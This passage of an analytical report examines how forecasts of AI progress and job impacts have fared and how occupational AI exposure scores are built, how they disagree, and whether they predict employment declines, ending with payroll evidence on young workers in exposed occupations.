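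| Americans who call computers and technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

OpenAI announced a much stronger model around the time the survey opened, which helped some respondents. Even so, the median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the five tests, underestimated progress on two others, and overestimated it only on SWE-bench Verified.

The errors were larger outside the tests, and they went in both directions. Revenue was nearly twice the forecast, partly because the survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure. Public concern was less than a third of the forecast. Some respondents expected concern to surge because of AI's effect on the job market, and Epoch AI notes that this hadn't happened. The survey's respondents were among the best informed about AI's abilities, but some still overestimated its early effect on work.

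### AI 2027 against its own timetable

*AI 2027* made unusually specific predictions, which its team has graded several times. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year of real progress covered about eight months of the story. *AI 2027* predicted that the best AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score by then was 74.5%. It also predicted that a leading AI company would be worth $500 billion by June 2025, a value OpenAI had reached by October. Its revenue prediction for the leading company was $18 billion, slightly below the roughly $20 billion that OpenAI reached.

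The 65% figure depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the results. Counting each of the fifteen predictions equally would give an average pace of 75% and a median of 84%. They averaged by category because seven of the fifteen concerned computing power, which they consider a less direct sign of progress than what AI can do.

By August, the team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had raised the estimate of progress to 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The scenario's biggest error was again about the public, since a survey measure of how much AI is on people's minds had not moved as predicted. The Chinese government also had not merged the country's AI projects, which the scenario imagined happening in mid-2026.

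In November the team concluded that its scenario had become too slow on its most important prediction, how much AI speeds up AI research. The conclusion rests mainly on METR's estimate for one company, Anthropic, which was that it was making progress at about twice the historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), that would put the speed-up due to AI five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the team's model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4%.

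The team has also revised its forecasts repeatedly. During 2025 it came to expect slower progress. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November all the team's forecasters expected AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. Frequent updating is good practice, but a reader who wants to score the team has to decide which version counts. Since August, the team has forecast only what would happen if development went as fast as technically possible. If governments or companies slow it down, nobody will be able to score those forecasts.

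### When will AI outperform professionals?

In a survey that ran from April to May 2026, the institute asked its panel about a milestone much closer to the question of jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a commercially available AI system that does two things:

- It outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, compared with performance in 2025.
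- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, assuming it did, a median date of 2050. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a date of 2047. The dates are later without that assumption. If an expert gives 80% and 2050 and, under the same assumption, a 25% chance before 2039 and 75% before 2065, their overall chance is only about 20% by 2039 and reaches 50% around 2057.

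Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development. Some of the large gap between their forecast and the panel's comes from the institute's wording. Panellists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, so someone who expects the panel to be slow to agree should give a later date. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to an earlier question of this kind because it asked for predictions of the panel's conclusions rather than of AI progress itself. The panel's organisers changed the wording in their report but said the main findings stood.

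Most of the gap, though, must reflect real disagreement about AI, and AI's abilities in late 2026 support earlier dates. In a December 2024 survey cited by Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though validating the result could take several years, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The panel also underestimated AI's progress on software. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured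 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The 2050 date could still be right, because the milestone requires AI to excel in *every* non-physical occupation. If AI outperformed nearly all programmers, accountants and translators by 2030 but not psychotherapists until 2050, the panel's date would be correct even though three large occupations had faced capable competition for twenty years. The date is therefore of very little use for predicting when AI will excel in any particular job.

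### Ninety per cent of the code

In March 2025, two months before his warning about entry-level jobs, Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months and might write essentially all of it within twelve. Those deadlines passed in September 2025 and March 2026. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent predictions, marks the forecast as missed. Amodei said in October 2025 that the forecast had come true at Anthropic and some of the companies it worked with.

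Both verdicts are defensible, because Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. A company can count the lines that its AI tools wrote, but nobody counts all the code in the world. A checkable version of the prediction would have named a group of firms and specified what counts as AI-written, such as whether that includes code that a person later rewrote.

Even if the forecast had come true everywhere, it would imply much less about jobs than it seems to. Suppose a developer spends 30% of the week writing code and the rest planning, testing, reviewing and talking to colleagues. If AI wrote 90% of that code, the developer would save 27% of the week, minus any time spent checking the code, and could produce at most 37% more.

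Estimates of the actual speed-up vary widely. The team's August update cites a METR study that found developers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 times in April 2026, and Kokotajlo estimated 2 times. Whatever the speed-up, firms would need fewer developers only if output per developer grew faster than demand for software. In his March remarks, Amodei said he expected programmers to become more productive as long as they still had to specify what the software should do, but expected AI to eventually take over that part too.

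Developer employment has clearly not fallen as much as the share of code that people write. Metaculus forecasters expect only a small fall in developer employment between 2025 and 2030, which would make no sense if most developers had already lost their jobs. BLS still expects growth. Neither forecast rules out a modest decline so far, or a sharper one among the youngest developers. But anyone who concluded from Amodei's March 2025 forecast that most programmers would be out of work by late 2026 would have been wrong, even if AI wrote nearly all the code at the companies he had in mind.

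### Does skill at predicting AI carry over to jobs?

Forecasters seem to have underrated what AI can do and overrated its short-run effect on employment. Superforecasters, most experts and the public all underrated AI's abilities, though this is less true of the AI Digest respondents. Until 2026, the *AI 2027* team instead expected faster progress than occurred. Company leaders also expected progress too soon, though Todd thinks only slightly. He suggests that what they say will happen in six months tends to happen in six to eighteen.

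Most forecasters have not overrated AI's economic effects so far. Todd notes that he and most others expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. A minority of AI Digest respondents did overrate the effect, as did some technologists, such as Hinton on radiology. Amodei's forecast of mass unemployment can't be judged yet because its deadline is 2030.

Forecasters also underestimated how much people would spend on AI and how often they would use it at work, so the lack of large job losses doesn't mean people have ignored AI. But AI use was small compared with the whole economy. If AI saved a third of the time on 5.7% of work tasks, it would save about 1.9% of all working time, and ordinary changes in hiring could easily hide an effect that small.

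People who follow AI closely deserve more weight than superforecasters on what AI will be able to do in the next year or two. No group has earned similar trust on jobs, because predicting "no large effect yet" took little skill and the harder forecasts are not due. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions was almost unrelated to their views about catastrophic risks by 2100. Employment forecasts may be different, and the tournament's question about labour force participation in rich countries, which comes due in 2030, will help to test this.

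Correcting forecasters' errors about AI progress would change their job forecasts only modestly. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave rapid AI progress a 14% chance. If the right figure were 50%, combining their own forecasts for rapid and slower progress in the new proportions would lower expected labour force participation in 2030 from 61.0% to about 60.3%, a difference of some two million people. To expect the 10% to 20% unemployment that Amodei describes, one would also have to believe that the economists are badly wrong about how capable AI affects employment, and no scored forecast has yet tested that.

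### Language models as forecasters

AI systems are becoming good forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that the best systems were about as accurate as the median superforecaster forecast on the benchmark's standard set of questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten of Metaculus' Pro Forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap had been 20 points a year earlier. Individual people still took the top four places in the 2026 contest.

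Forecasts about jobs are harder to test. They often take years to resolve, and the most useful ones are conditional, such as a forecast of employment in 2030 if AI stops improving. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions among those where nobody yet knows how well AI's forecasting skill carries over.

Researchers tested language models on job forecasts in October 2025, using an index of US job postings by sector and a global dataset of occupational changes expected from AI. Prompts that broke the task into steps made the forecasts more stable, and performance varied greatly between sectors and time horizons. The global dataset consists of projections, so a model could match it and still be wrong about employment.

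A better test would have the models forecast next year's employment in all 830 or so OEWS occupations, which no human panel has time to do, and score the forecasts each time BLS publishes new data. Over three or four years, that would yield thousands of scored forecasts, though they would not be independent.

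## How is exposure to AI measured, and does it predict job losses?

Most economists who study AI and jobs start with an exposure score for each occupation rather than a forecast. The score measures how much of the occupation's work AI could do or speed up. If the most exposed occupations shrank first, a forecaster could turn expected AI progress into a list of jobs at risk. But researchers' scores differ on which jobs are exposed, and the two that economists use most have been poor guides to which office jobs are shrinking.

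### How to build an exposure score

Nearly every exposure score starts from O*NET, the US government database that Frey and Osborne used. It lists the tasks of about 900 occupations and rates how much each occupation relies on 52 abilities, such as oral comprehension. Researchers judge what AI can do with each task or ability, then average these judgements for each occupation, often giving more weight to the tasks or abilities that matter most in the job.

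Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans rated abilities. As Eckhardt and Goldschlag explain in *AI and Jobs* (2025), they asked about 2,000 online gig workers how ten uses of AI, such as translation and image recognition, relate to each ability. Adding up the answers gives each ability an AI score, *a*. An occupation's exposure is the average of these scores, weighted by how prevalent (*p*) and how important (*i*) each ability is in the job:

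exposure = Σ(*a* × *p* × *i*) / Σ(*p* × *i*)

Felten and colleagues rescaled the results so that the average occupation scores 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Genetic counsellors and financial examiners have the highest scores, and dancers are near the bottom. The scores date from 2021, before ChatGPT. A high score could mean that AI will help workers in that occupation or replace them.

Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock rated tasks instead. For each task they asked whether a language model could at least halve the time it takes, without loss of quality. They put a task in class E1 if the model could do this alone, in E2 if it would need extra software built around it, and in E0 if it could not do it. (A small class, E3, covers tasks that need image capabilities, and most researchers count it with E2.) People familiar with language models rated the tasks, and so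 did GPT-4, separately. The preferred score, β, gives half weight to tasks that need extra software:

β = (E1 tasks + ½ × E2 tasks) / all tasks

Two variants change that weight. The α score ignores E2 tasks, and the γ score counts them in full.

Both methods measure what AI could do in principle. In a March 2026 report for Anthropic, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory measured what people use it for, which they call observed exposure. A task scores zero unless Eloundou and colleagues rated it E1 or E2 and it appears at least 100 times in work-related use of Claude. A task that meets both conditions scores 0.5 + 0.5 × the share of that use in which people hand the task over to Claude instead of working on it with Claude. Massenkoff and McCrory then average the task scores for each occupation, weighted by Claude's estimates of how much time workers spend on each task.

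Observed exposure is much lower than theoretical exposure. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could speed up 94% of the work, but Claude covered only 33%. About 30% of American workers, including cooks and lifeguards, have an observed exposure of zero. One task that Eloundou and colleagues rated as fully exposed, authorising drug refills for pharmacies, did not appear in the Claude data.

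### One occupation, scored three ways

About 2.7 million customer service representatives in the United States answer routine questions, take orders and handle complaints. Singulariki's *Customer Service Representatives*, a web page that republishes the main scores, shows how they rate on the first two methods.

The job scores 1.0 on the Felten method, one standard deviation above the average occupation, because it depends heavily on understanding and producing speech. Several of the method's ten uses of AI relate to those abilities.

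Under the Eloundou method, the job has an α of 0.1, a β of 0.6 and a γ of 1.0. If the fifteen tasks O*NET lists for the job count equally, only one split fits those rounded figures. A language model alone could halve the time for two tasks, and the other thirteen would need extra software for the same saving. This makes β (2 + ½ × 13) / 15 = 0.57.

Suppose people use Claude to talk to customers often enough to pass the minimum for observed exposure, and hand the task over completely in 80% of cases. The task would then score 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. Massenkoff and McCrory rank customer service representatives second among occupations, behind computer programmers at 75% and ahead of data entry keyers at 67%. The representatives' main tasks increasingly appear in requests that companies' own software sends to Claude.

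| Method | Score | Rank among occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues | 1.0 standard deviation above average | 72nd percentile |
| Eloundou and colleagues | 0.6, or anything from 0.1 to 1.0 depending on the weight for extra software | 95th percentile, with extra software counted in full |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | Between 67% and 75% | Second |

So on the Felten score more than a quarter of occupations are more exposed than customer service, while on observed exposure only one is.

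### How far do the measures disagree?

In *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, Steele and Cruz (2026) compared six earlier measures with one of their own, based on records of what people ask Claude and ChatGPT. Each method leads to a different pair of most exposed occupations:

| Measure | What the researchers rated | Most exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Obstacles to automation | Telemarketers, insurance underwriters |
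| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Suitability for machine learning | Mechanical drafters, morticians |
| Webb | Overlap between tasks and AI patents | Wastewater treatment operators, civil engineering technicians |
| Felten and colleagues | Abilities | Genetic counsellors, financial examiners |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Tasks a language model could fully automate | Telephone operators, telemarketers |
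| Steele and Cruz | Use of Claude and ChatGPT | Database warehouse specialists, business intelligence analysts |

Webb's score is high for technicians who work with equipment because inventors patent machines more readily than chatbot products. Scores that agree with each other are a better guide. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 between the Felten and Eloundou scores, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Webb's score has almost no correlation with either.

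But the Felten and Eloundou scores may agree because both measure something other than AI. *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* argues that scores based on people's or AI models' judgements mostly reflect how much thinking a job involves. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) report a result that fits this. Given two tasks that GPT-4 rated as E1 or E2, one that people use Claude for and one that they don't, the Eloundou ratings identify the one people use Claude for only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The ratings are much better at telling physical tasks from desk work, but a simpler measure could do that too.

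Scores based on actual use have a different problem, which is that they depend on who the users are. People in computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude but 3.4% of US employment, according to *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026). Food preparation workers account for 0.7% of the conversations and 8.8% of employment. A task can fall short of Massenkoff and McCrory's minimum of 100 uses because the people who do it use another AI product, or none.

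BLS tried to combine the approaches when it published its 2025–35 projections in August 2026. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* uses five sources. Three are theoretical: the Felten score, the Eloundou scores and a similar score by Eisfeldt and colleagues. The other two are based on use of Claude and of Microsoft's Copilot. BLS converted each score into a percentile rank, then took the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two usage ranks. It then used a clustering algorithm to sort the occupations into four categories, from "low" to "very high".

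This reduces the effect of quirks in any one score, but the categories only compare occupations with each other, so no occupation would change category if AI improved equally at every task. The theoretical ranks also reflect AI from mid-2023 or earlier.

BLS warns that an occupation's exposure category is not a forecast of job growth or decline, and its own projections differ within the same category. TechInformed reports that 206 occupations, about a quarter of the total, are in the "very high" category. Among these, BLS expects the number of customer service representatives to fall 5% by 2035 and the number of web developers to grow nearly 4%.

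### Who rates the tasks, and where is the cut-off?

When researchers use an AI model to rate tasks, the scores can depend on which model they choose. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) gave three leading models the same tasks and instructions, and average exposure was 3.6 times as high with one model as with another. In an example from the FT's *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*, GPT-4 rated economists 10% exposed, GPT-5 just over 50% and Claude 80%. Newer models may have more information about what newer AI can do, but that probably doesn't explain all of the gap.

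For *Nine Raters, One Index* (2026), a study of British jobs, Henseke, Davies and colleagues had nine models rate 44 work activities in each of 25 occupational groups. They counted an activity as exposed if AI could save a quarter of the time it takes, whereas Eloundou and colleagues required half. The share of jobs with a score above 0.5 ranged from less than 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model. The models' rankings of jobs were much more similar, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92. Henseke and colleagues therefore use only each job's rank, which is sensible because a figure such as "38% of jobs are highly exposed" mostly reflects the choice of model.

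*AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) found that eight models' assessments differed most for administrative and clerical tasks. This makes job losses harder to predict, because office support is the largest source of projected losses in the BLS figures.

The share of workers counted as exposed depends as much on the cut-off as on who rates the tasks. The AI company Cohere (2026) cites Eloundou and colleagues' best-known finding, that 80% of American workers have jobs in which language models affect at least 10% of the tasks. The figure drops to 19% if the cut-off is half of the tasks.

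Tasks that need extra software get half weight. Mouchel and colleagues recalculated the number of exposed workers with other weights, using both GPT-4's original ratings and a new index. An occupation counts as exposed if its score is above 0.5. To build the new index, they had seven AI models rate each task with the help of news and research articles, then adjusted the ratings to fit records of Claude use.

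| Weight for tasks that need extra software | Exposed workers, original ratings | Exposed workers, new index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 8.6 million |
| 0.25 | 10.5 million | 16.8 million |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 30.1 million |
| 0.75 | 61.5 million | 38.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 45.0 million |

Customer service representatives, for example, count as exposed only at some weights. They have two E1 tasks and thirteen E2 tasks, so their score is above 0.5 only if the weight is more than about 0.42. At a weight of 0.25, nobody in the occupation counts as exposed. Data cannot settle the right weight, as Mouchel and colleagues point out, because choosing it means deciding how much credit to give software that companies have not built yet. I think a low weight is harder to defend in late 2026 than it was in 2023, because companies have since built much of the software that raters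 could then only imagine.

Scores for individual occupations also change a lot under the new index, even at the usual weight of one half. Paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89, while court reporters fall from 0.96 to 0.21. Someone using the original ratings to choose a career would have seen court reporting as much more exposed than paralegal work, but the new index reverses that order.

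### Levanon's test

Massenkoff and McCrory compared their measure with BLS projections, which are themselves forecasts. An occupation with 10 percentage points more observed exposure has projected growth about 0.6 points lower over the decade to 2034, which they consider a slight relationship. The Eloundou score alone shows no relationship with projected growth. Yin and Ogut found that the link between observed exposure and projected growth shrinks by 45% after they correct for the mix of occupations among Claude's users. The BLS projections are also not fully independent of the exposure measures, because the estimates that guide BLS research include the Felten and Eloundou scores, according to BLS slides.

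The economist Gad Levanon compared the scores with actual employment in a 2026 analysis of the OEWS, the yearly employer survey. He first had to separate an occupation's fortunes from those of the industries that employ it. Suppose the number of receptionists falls by 5% in retail, where total employment falls by 2%, and by 3% in finance, where it grows by 1%. Relative to their industries, receptionists are down by 3% and 4%. Levanon did this for all occupations at once by fitting the equation

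change in log employment = industry effect + occupation effect + error

to every combination of occupation and industry, giving more weight to the larger ones. The occupation effect is the growth that the mix of industries does not explain, measured relative to the average job. The method needs occupations that are spread over several industries, so it covers only about 46% of employment and leaves out most of healthcare and education.

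He then took 29 groups of white-collar occupations and compared their growth from 2023 to 2025 with their exposure. The correlation was +0.28 for the Felten score, so more exposed groups tended to grow faster, and +0.05 for the Eloundou score, which is close to no relationship. If exposure predicted job losses, both correlations would be clearly negative. Levanon's figures for some of the groups and occupations are below.

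| Growth per year, adjusted for industry | 2015–19 | 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | +3.2% | −4.2% |
| Information and record clerks | +0.8% | −4.4% |
| Art and design workers | +2.8% | −2.7% |
| Human resources specialists | +6.6% | +1.6% |
| Secretaries | −2.5% | +0.9% |
| Lawyers | +1.8% | +2.5% |
| Engineers | +1.6% | +2.9% |
| Life scientists | +2.0% | +4.1% |
| Managers of functions such as finance and IT | +4.7% | +5.5% |

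With only 29 groups, chance could strongly affect these correlations. If the groups were a random sample, the 95% range for the correlation would be about −0.10 to +0.59 with the Felten score and −0.32 to +0.41 with the Eloundou score. A strong negative correlation looks unlikely for both scores, but a weak one is still possible for the Eloundou score.

Restricting the test to white-collar work also makes it harder for exposure scores to predict job losses, since much of their variation is between desk jobs and manual jobs. I think the restriction is fair, because someone worried about AI and office work already knows that roofers are less exposed than accountants and needs to know which office workers are at risk.

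### Levanon's explanation and his predictions

Levanon thinks exposure scores miss what is left of a job once AI has taken over the tasks it can do. He says this depends on the job's codifiability, meaning how completely it can be reduced to a process that people can specify and whose results they can check. If AI takes over most of a records clerk's tasks, hardly any job remains, but if it takes over the same share of a manager's tasks, someone must still make decisions, persuade people and answer for the results. O*NET's task lists omit this accountability because it belongs to the position rather than to any one task.

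Codifiability differs from the older idea that computers replace routine work. Translation takes skill and is not routine, but a client can specify the job and check the result. Levanon finds that the number of translators has fallen. He sees the same pattern within computing, where programmers write code to someone else's specification and software developers decide what to build. From 2023 to 2025, programmer employment shrank, while employment grew by about 2% a year for developers and 17% for data scientists.

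Levanon's codifiability explanation fits these cases well, but he arrived at it after seeing which occupations had shrunk, and he has not published a codifiability score that others could test. Employment of secretaries, the traditional example of office workers replaced by machines, has started growing again. He suggests that earlier software had already removed the codifiable part of their work, but admits that he came up with this reading after the fact. Because the theory can explain both the fall in clerks and the rise in secretaries, people who haven't seen the employment figures need to rate all 830 or so occupations before the next data arrive to test it.

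Observed exposure is the obvious alternative, since it ranks programmers, customer service representatives and data entry keyers highest, but Levanon did not test it. Matching the job losses of 2023 to 2025 would prove little, because Massenkoff and McCrory used records of Claude use from August and November 2025, after those losses. Companies may have turned to AI in departments they were already shrinking. The measure could still predict job losses from 2026 onwards, which would be a fair test.

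Levanon makes predictions that later data can contradict. He expects each new OEWS release, beginning with the one due in 2027, to show a deeper decline in clerical work. He expects employment of human resources specialists and insurance underwriters, which has stopped growing, to start falling. He also expects employment to start falling within two to three years in three occupations where it was still growing or roughly flat: claims adjusters, compensation and benefits specialists, and cost estimators.

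These predictions are more specific than most forecasts by AI company leaders, but they lack a size, a probability and a baseline. "Turn" could mean a fall of 0.1%. An occupation with flat employment has perhaps an even chance of shrinking slightly in any period, so a small decline in all three would be weak evidence for the theory. A stricter version for claims adjusters would be: "There is a *p*% chance that OEWS employment of claims adjusters, examiners and investigators will be at least 5% lower in May 2029 than in May 2026, after adjustment for industry." The 5% is my choice, and Levanon would have to supply *p*. If employment fell that much in all three occupations while the neighbouring jobs that demand more judgement kept growing, the result would be hard to attribute to chance.

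### Could something other than AI explain the pattern?

One reader of Levanon's article objected that companies hired too many office and customer service staff between 2020 and 2022 and have been correcting for it since. Adjusting for industry can't rule this out. If retailers, banks and insurers all overstaffed their call centres, customer service jobs would later decline within each industry, just as they would if chatbots were answering the calls.

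The objection is stronger because BLS pools three years of survey answers in each OEWS estimate, so Levanon's change "from 2023 to 2025" is closer to a change from early 2022 to early 2024. That period covers much of the correction after the pandemic, but early in 2024 only about 5% of US businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services, according to Eckhardt and Goldschlag. Levanon argues that the delay makes his estimates a minimum, because the data contain little from the years when companies adopted AI fastest. A later effect could be larger, but the delay also makes it less likely that AI caused the decline he has already measured.

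Levanon replies that a general hiring slowdown should not hit programmers and spare developers, or hit clerks and spare managers in the same industries. This is a good answer to the idea of a general slowdown but a weaker one to overhiring, since companies may have overhired for some jobs more than others. Later data will help distinguish overhiring from AI, because a correction should end once staffing is back to normal, whereas AI should keep pushing employment down as it improves. In the year to May 2025, customer service employment fell by another 130,180, or 4.8%, according to the Daily Herald's report on the OEWS figures.

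Higher interest rates are the most likely explanation for job losses in lending. Rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, people took out fewer loans, and lenders needed fewer staff. Levanon accepts this and says his data can't separate the effect of interest rates from any effect of automation. He also sets aside film and television jobs, which fell during the 2023 strikes.

Programmer numbers were falling long before ChatGPT, so their continued decline is little evidence of an effect from AI. Customer service employment was still growing in the late 2010s, so an earlier decline isn't a problem there. Levanon correlates exposure with growth in 2023 to 2025, not with the change in growth since 2015 to 2019, so the results don't account for earlier trends. Professional jobs may have been outgrowing clerical ones for decades. If so, the Felten score, which is high for jobs that involve a lot of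 thinking, would have been positively correlated with growth before ChatGPT too. AI could then have slowed growth in the most exposed occupations without making the correlation negative.

### Were the scores ever meant to predict job losses?

Most people who build exposure scores would say the scores aren't meant to predict job losses. Eloundou and colleagues state that their score does not distinguish work that AI replaces from work that it supports, and BLS says the same of its categories. On this view, Levanon has refuted a claim that these scores were never meant to support. But Massenkoff and McCrory introduce observed exposure as a measure of "AI displacement risk", so their measure at least should be tested against job losses. And an economist who looks for job losses among exposed workers is assuming that exposure and losses go together, whatever the score was meant to measure.

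Eckhardt and Goldschlag describe one way that assumption can fail even when AI destroys jobs. A firm might have one highly skilled worker and two less skilled ones. If AI takes over a third of the skilled worker's tasks, the firm can give that worker some of the less skilled workers' tasks, and it then needs only one less skilled worker. AI has eliminated a job, but the person who lost it was in an occupation with low exposure.

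A list that combines exposure with judgement about whether AI will replace workers seems to predict job losses better. BLS flagged 18 occupations, with about 10 million jobs, as likely to be affected by AI. Their employment fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025 while total employment grew by 0.8%, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026). Medical secretaries and assistants are growing in number along with healthcare, while the other 17 occupations shrank by 1.6%, their second annual decline in a row. But BLS relies partly on past trends, so it may have flagged some occupations that were already shrinking. Excluding medical secretaries after seeing the result also makes the list look more accurate.

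### What follows for studies that compare employment with exposure

Many studies of AI's effect on jobs regress employment on an exposure score to estimate how much employment changes, on average, as exposure rises. Levanon's result is a reason to be cautious when such a study finds no effect. Suppose AI shrinks half of the highly exposed occupations by 5% and helps the other half grow by 5%. The average effect of exposure is then zero, although AI has affected all of these occupations and many people have lost their jobs. Levanon goes further and says such studies test their own exposure measure, which I think is too strong. A study that finds no effect is still good evidence against the claim that AI is destroying exposed jobs across the board, which is roughly what Amodei forecast for entry-level work.

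Errors in the score also distort the estimate. Yin and Ogut describe a usage-based score as *λ* times true exposure plus noise, where *λ* depends on who uses the platform. If *κ* is the variance of true exposure divided by the variance of the noise, the estimated effect is the true effect multiplied by *λκ* / (*λ*²*κ* + 1). With *κ* = 4, a score that rises one for one with true exposure (*λ* = 1) gives an estimate that is 80% of the true effect. If the platform's users come mainly from exposed occupations, so that *λ* = 2, the estimate falls to 47% of the true effect. Collecting more conversations from the same users would not correct this.

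Yin and Ogut then ran one regression on US census data for 2015 to 2024 with ten versions of the score, changing only the source of the usage records. The largest estimated effect on employment was 1.9 times the smallest. The effect changed sign when the records covered business use of Claude instead of consumer use. The formula can't produce a change of sign as long as the score rises with true exposure, so the scores must also reflect other differences between occupations. Results from theoretical scores also vary with how the scores are made. Yin and colleagues, using the same data and method, found a significant negative effect on employment in US counties with one AI rater and an insignificant positive effect with another.

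Remote work is probably the most important of those other differences, because most jobs that AI can help with can be done from home. Steele and Cruz cite a study of four countries in which AI exposure and remote work had a correlation of 0.7, and remote work explained the fall in entry-level hiring better than AI did. In Henseke and colleagues' data on British job adverts, adverts for more exposed occupations fell after 2022 relative to others, whichever of the nine AI raters was used to measure exposure. Once the researchers allowed occupations suited to remote work to follow a separate path over time, the relative change became a significant increase under seven of the raters and a small decrease under the other two.

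Their finding on pay was more consistent, with the gap between more and less exposed occupations narrowing under every rater. But the gap had begun to narrow before ChatGPT, so agreement among the raters does not show that AI was the cause. A convincing study would need to find an effect in the same direction with several scores and raters, show that exposed and unexposed occupations were on similar paths before late 2022, and account for remote work. It would also need an exposure score that distinguishes AI replacing workers from AI assisting them, and the researchers would have to fix that score before looking at the employment data.

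## What has happened to employment in exposed occupations since 2022?

US unemployment fell from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Payroll employment was essentially unchanged from October, down by 6,000. Unemployment is still far below the 10% to 20% that Amodei thought possible by 2030.

Recent graduates have had a harder time in the job market. The New York Fed's *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates* tracks people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. Their unemployment rate rose from 3.6% in March 2019 to 5.6% in March 2026, then fell to 5.2% in the third quarter, according to the news report *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026). They were slightly less likely to be unemployed than the average worker in early 2019, but are now more likely to be. The share working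 in jobs that generally don't require a degree rose slightly to 42.5%. But the occupations that young graduates usually enter have grown, according to *Class of 2026* from EPI, a Washington think tank.

Generative AI is one of several possible causes of the changes in employment in exposed occupations. Others from the same period include the pandemic, a hiring boom, a steep rise in interest rates and the spread of remote work. To isolate AI's effect, economists compare workers in exposed occupations with workers in other occupations, and their results depend on which workers they compare and the start date they choose.

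### Young workers in payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), reports the best-known figure, a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. The paper uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million US workers. Its main sample follows a fixed set of firms that together employ 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. This is enough to track one narrow age group in particular occupations, which the CPS can't do reliably.

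In August 2026 Brynjolfsson and colleagues extended the data to June 2026 and switched to a simpler headline figure. They sorted occupations into five groups by their Eloundou score. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two most exposed groups fell by 11%, while the number in the other three groups grew by 10%. The exposed occupations therefore had 19% fewer young workers than if they had grown as fast as the others.

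This is a difference-in-differences comparison, which takes the change in a group that AI might affect and subtracts the change in a group that it should affect less. The result measures AI's effect only if the two groups would have changed at the same rate without AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%. These results are compatible with a large gap among the young because young workers make up less than 10% of the sample. About 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. The whole shortfall is therefore at most 1.2% of the jobs in the sample, too little to stand out in national totals.

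Firms created the gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. Since 2022, both hiring and separations, which include resignations and layoffs, have slowed for workers of all ages. Separation rates fell at least as much for young workers in the most exposed occupations as for those in the least exposed, but a gap in hiring rates opened between the two groups. Axios described the same pattern when it reported Amodei's forecast.

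The 19% shortfall is not directly comparable with the 13% and 16% in earlier versions of the paper, which were calculated differently. By the new measure, the shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% eleven months later. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* updates the main results with new payroll data.

### How much of the gap do the controls remove?

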